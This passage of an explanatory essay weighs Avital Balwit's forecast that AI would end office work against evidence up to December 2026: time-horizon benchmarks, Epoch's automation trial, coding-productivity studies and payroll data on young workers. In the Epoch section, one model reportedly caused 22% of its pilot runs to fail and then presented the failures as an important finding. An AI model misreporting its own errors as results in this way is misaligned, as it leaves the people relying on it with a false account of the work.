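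Cowen also disagrees with Balwit about leisure. She had pointed to 150 years of falling working hours. He notes that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in the 1930s that people would work 15 hours a week, and that few people work so little. Much of the extra leisure has gone into longer retirements. Cowen thinks AI may make people busier for years, because those who learn to use it early gain so much over those who wait. He says he already works harder because of it, and at 64 he does not expect to see the "leisure dividend" unless AI greatly extends his life. In his view, people would have too much meaning to cope with, and the empty days Balwit wrote about would come much later, if at all.

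Cowen's prediction about status is the hardest to reconcile with her argument. He expects successful lawyers, consultants and financiers to lose ground to people who take up AI faster. They would still earn a good living, but he thinks people who lose status suffer more than those who gain it benefit. Balwit had hoped shame would fade once almost nobody worked. If Cowen is right, most people will keep working while particular professions decline, and people in those professions will still be able to compare themselves with many successful neighbours.

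Balwit's own writing about meaning had also changed by then. In 2024 she had looked to AI to help people find a purpose. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, from May 2026, she writes that many people around her have reasoned their way to strange conclusions about AI that "seem on track to play out", yet have no answer for "what makes for a life well lived". She thinks religion has been the most durable way of combining wonder, belonging and morality, and she values it as a reminder to be humble in work where overconfidence could be "catastrophic". She has not withdrawn her forecast, but she now describes "intense, world-shaping work" as one of the oldest ways in which people find meaning, and they would lose that work if the forecast came true.

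## The forecast compared with the record up to December 2026

In December 2026, Balwit's three-year date was five months away and her five-year date was nearly two and a half years away. So far, her claims about what AI would be able to do have held up well, and much better than her claims about jobs, though the evidence on jobs is thinner and older.

### Code and mathematics

Neither of the weaknesses that Balwit conceded in 2024, in long stretches of code and in mathematics, lasted.

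For code, the most useful measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. It then fits a curve for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

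In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a newer and harder set of tasks. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

The exact number of hours is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. An error as large as the usual difference in people's working speeds would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62. The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias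 that remains untested.

The difficulty of a task for AI also doesn't rise steadily with the time it takes people. Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people two minutes were hardly easier for AI than tasks taking thirty. Extending models' time horizons from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending them from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This counts in favour of Balwit's forecast, because most of the progress since March 2025 has been in the range where longer tasks really are harder.

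Progress in mathematics has been even greater. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, according to Clark in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Very few people could have done this work, whereas Balwit's forecast required AI only to match an average employee.

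### Ordinary office work

Most employees, however, do not work mainly on problems with a checkable answer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. The usual horizon also allows for failure half the time, which few employers would accept. METR does not report a horizon at 99% reliability because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

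Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference between tests and real work is enormous. He compared figures that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside the companies with extrapolations from METR's data, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolation for September 2026 is 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes.

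The comparison is rough. The 26.7 hours is a projection from other benchmarks, not a METR measurement, and staff may give AI some tasks that nobody could complete. Anthropic has not published comparable data and may be ahead of both companies. Even if Naam's figure for OpenAI were ten times too low, the true figure would be only two hours.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has run the test closest to Balwit's own. It gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. Epoch would hand over a task only to a model that scored 100%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

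The mistakes were often failures of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a graphic, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow. A person would have had to find and fix such mistakes in every task.

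In November Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...* that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor in analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

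This is good evidence against Balwit's claim about remote work, at least so far. But the result understates what the models can do. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch removes each task that a model masters, the remaining test will always show models failing. Epoch's researchers are also probably better at their work than the average office employee.

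### More code, few more products

Employers can put the new capability to use most easily in software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, so the extra code does not seem to have been unusually faulty.

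However, pull requests vary in size, and developers whose employer wants twice as many can split their work into smaller ones. The low rate of reversals also reflects only the mistakes that somebody noticed. The study shows that a company can get much more code from the same staff, but it is weaker evidence that customers got twice as much useful software.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured both coding and finished software among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's summary, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match the extra code either.

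A simple calculation shows how both numbers can be true. Suppose that writing code takes up a share s of the work behind a release, and that AI makes this part k times faster while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

A 180% increase in coding means that k is 2.8. For releases to rise by 30%, s must be about 0.36, so coding would be a little over a third of the work. The rest might be deciding what to build, reviewing it, testing it and dealing with customers. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only about 56% until the other tasks sped up too. The real figures need not fit this model exactly, but it explains why very fast coding has not led to a very large increase in new products.

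It also shows a gap in Balwit's step from tasks to jobs. A developer who finishes coding in a fraction of the time still has the other two-thirds of the job to do. This remaining work protects employment only while people do it better than AI and customers want more software. If customers don't want more, a company could use the time saved to produce the same software with fewer people.

### Unemployment and the young

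The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put unemployment at 4.0% in May 2024, when the essay appeared, and at 4.4% in December 2025. This small rise is nothing like the end of office work. But the later figure is a year old, and the unemployment rate would not capture all of the damage anyway, because a graduate who cannot find an office job and works in a café instead counts as employed.

The bureau's forecasters agreed with Balwit on the direction of employment for only one of the occupations she named, customer service. They expected customer service jobs to fall by 5% from 2024 to 2034, jobs for paralegals and legal assistants to stay about level, jobs for writers and authors to grow by 4%, and jobs for software developers and testers to grow by 15%. These projections rely heavily on past trends, so they would probably miss a sudden change.

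The best-known evidence that AI has already led to job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 Stanford paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used monthly records for millions of workers, up to July 2025, from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do, and compared workers of different ages within each group.

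From late 2022 to July 2025, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6% among people aged 22 to 25 and rose by 6–9% among older workers. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, and employment also fell among young customer service workers. Pay hardly changed, which suggests that employers reduced hiring rather than pay.

Some of these young people may simply have worked for companies that were in trouble. To allow for this, the researchers estimated a model for each age group:

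log E[n(f, q, t)] = a(f, q) + b(f, t) + c(q, t)

Here n is the number of workers that company f employs in exposure group q in month t. The term a covers the company's usual mix of staff, b covers anything that affected all its workers of that age in a given month, such as a hiring freeze, and c is the remaining change, which is associated with exposure to AI. On this measure, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task outright, and did not appear where they mostly use it as an assistant.

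The main dispute is whether AI caused this. Other possible causes are the steep rise in American interest rates from March 2022, excessive hiring by technology companies during the pandemic, and a 2022 tax change that made developers more expensive to employ. The term b accounts for these explanations only if they affected all of a company's young workers equally, but a company short of money might well cut junior programmers and keep its young receptionists. The researchers answer that the pattern remains when they leave out technology companies and computer occupations, which makes these explanations less convincing.

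The decline began in late 2022, just as OpenAI released ChatGPT. The models of that winter were weaker than the ones Balwit described in 2024, so employers could hardly have replaced many programmers with them. AI may explain more of the later decline than of its start.

In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, the Budget Lab at Yale (2025) found no clear disruption in the American workforce as a whole. It compared how quickly the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed as computers and the internet spread. The two studies are compatible, because workers in their early twenties in exposed jobs are too small a group to show up clearly in national figures.

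Balwit ranked workers by occupation, with copywriters at risk before plumbers. If the Stanford researchers are right, AI's effect on employment depends as much on age, a pattern she did not describe. In their payroll data, experienced developers had better prospects than new ones. A 50-year-old software worker who read the essay would have been too worried, at least up to mid-2025, but a student hoping to enter the field had good reason to worry.

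### What Anthropic's leaders expect and report

Dario Amodei, Balwit's boss, has made a forecast that is easier to check than hers. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, calls the period humanity is entering "both turbulent and inevitable" and repeats the warning about entry-level jobs.

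His five years end in May 2030, a year after Balwit's. The early end of his range, May 2026, has passed. American unemployment peaked at 10% after the financial crisis of 2008, so even his lower figure would mean unemployment as high as in a severe recession. The 13% relative decline in the Stanford study is in the direction he predicted but far short of half. Like Balwit, he and Clark have a commercial reason to overrate the technology.

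Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, describes more concretely how AI has changed work there. He went on paternity leave in November 2025 and came back in late February 2026, after the company had released its Opus 4.6 model. Some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and instead spent their time giving the model tasks, managing it and checking the results. Claude now wrote most of the company's code, and the total amount had "exploded".

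Beyond programming, Claude also produced many of the documents staff use to reason about strategy, so people had to find ways to show how much of a document Claude had written and how much of it they endorsed. Clark thinks people are moving into a "verification layer" on top of the AI systems' work. This matches Balwit's 2025 description of herself as an editor-in-chief. It also fits the study by He and colleagues, in which developers' output grew faster than people could review it.

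Clark reports that AI has changed how many people Anthropic expects to hire in some teams, and which kinds of people it wants, but he gives no numbers and does not describe mass redundancies. He says very experienced people have become more valuable because their work is now limited by which projects they can imagine. Anthropic also looks for people early in their careers who grew up with language models, and for specialists from other fields, who can now use Claude for work that once required engineers' help. He expects teams to be smaller but far more numerous.

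This is useful evidence because Anthropic had adopted AI about as thoroughly as any company could and was still hiring. But it is a poor guide to other employers, because Anthropic was growing so fast that it could use almost any amount of extra output. An insurance company whose staff became twice as productive would not necessarily have twice as many policies to sell.

His predictions fit the order in which Balwit expects occupations to be automated. He expects companies that AI runs by itself to earn tens of millions of dollars by November 2027, and two-legged robots to begin useful work alongside tradespeople in April 2028, about a year before her five-year date. Those robots would still be far from replacing the tradespeople, so even on this optimistic schedule her manual workers would keep their jobs for some time.

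Balwit was probably still at Anthropic two years after the essay. An undated Aalborg University course page lists her as Amodei's chief of staff, and in May 2026 she wrote in the present tense about her influence over how AI turns out. Neither source confirms that she held the same post in December 2026. Her departure would not in itself prove her right, because her forecast was that AI would make her job unnecessary, not just that she would leave it.

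| Claim in the essay | Record up to December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models will overcome their limits in code and mathematics | Borne out | Time horizons of up to 27 hours; the disproof of Erdős's conjecture |
| AI will do essentially anything a remote worker can do, and do it better | Partly | Strong results on checkable tasks, but no model met Epoch's employee standard |
| Companies will heavily automate copywriting, tax preparation and customer service, with software and contract law following | Partly | Clear for writing code; much weaker for the other occupations |
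| Employment in knowledge work will end | Not so far | Unemployment of 4.4% in December 2025; losses mainly among young workers in exposed jobs |
| Manual workers will keep their jobs for much longer than five years | Too early to say | The five years end in May 2029 |
| Balwit's own working life may end within three or five years | Too early to say | Neither date has passed |
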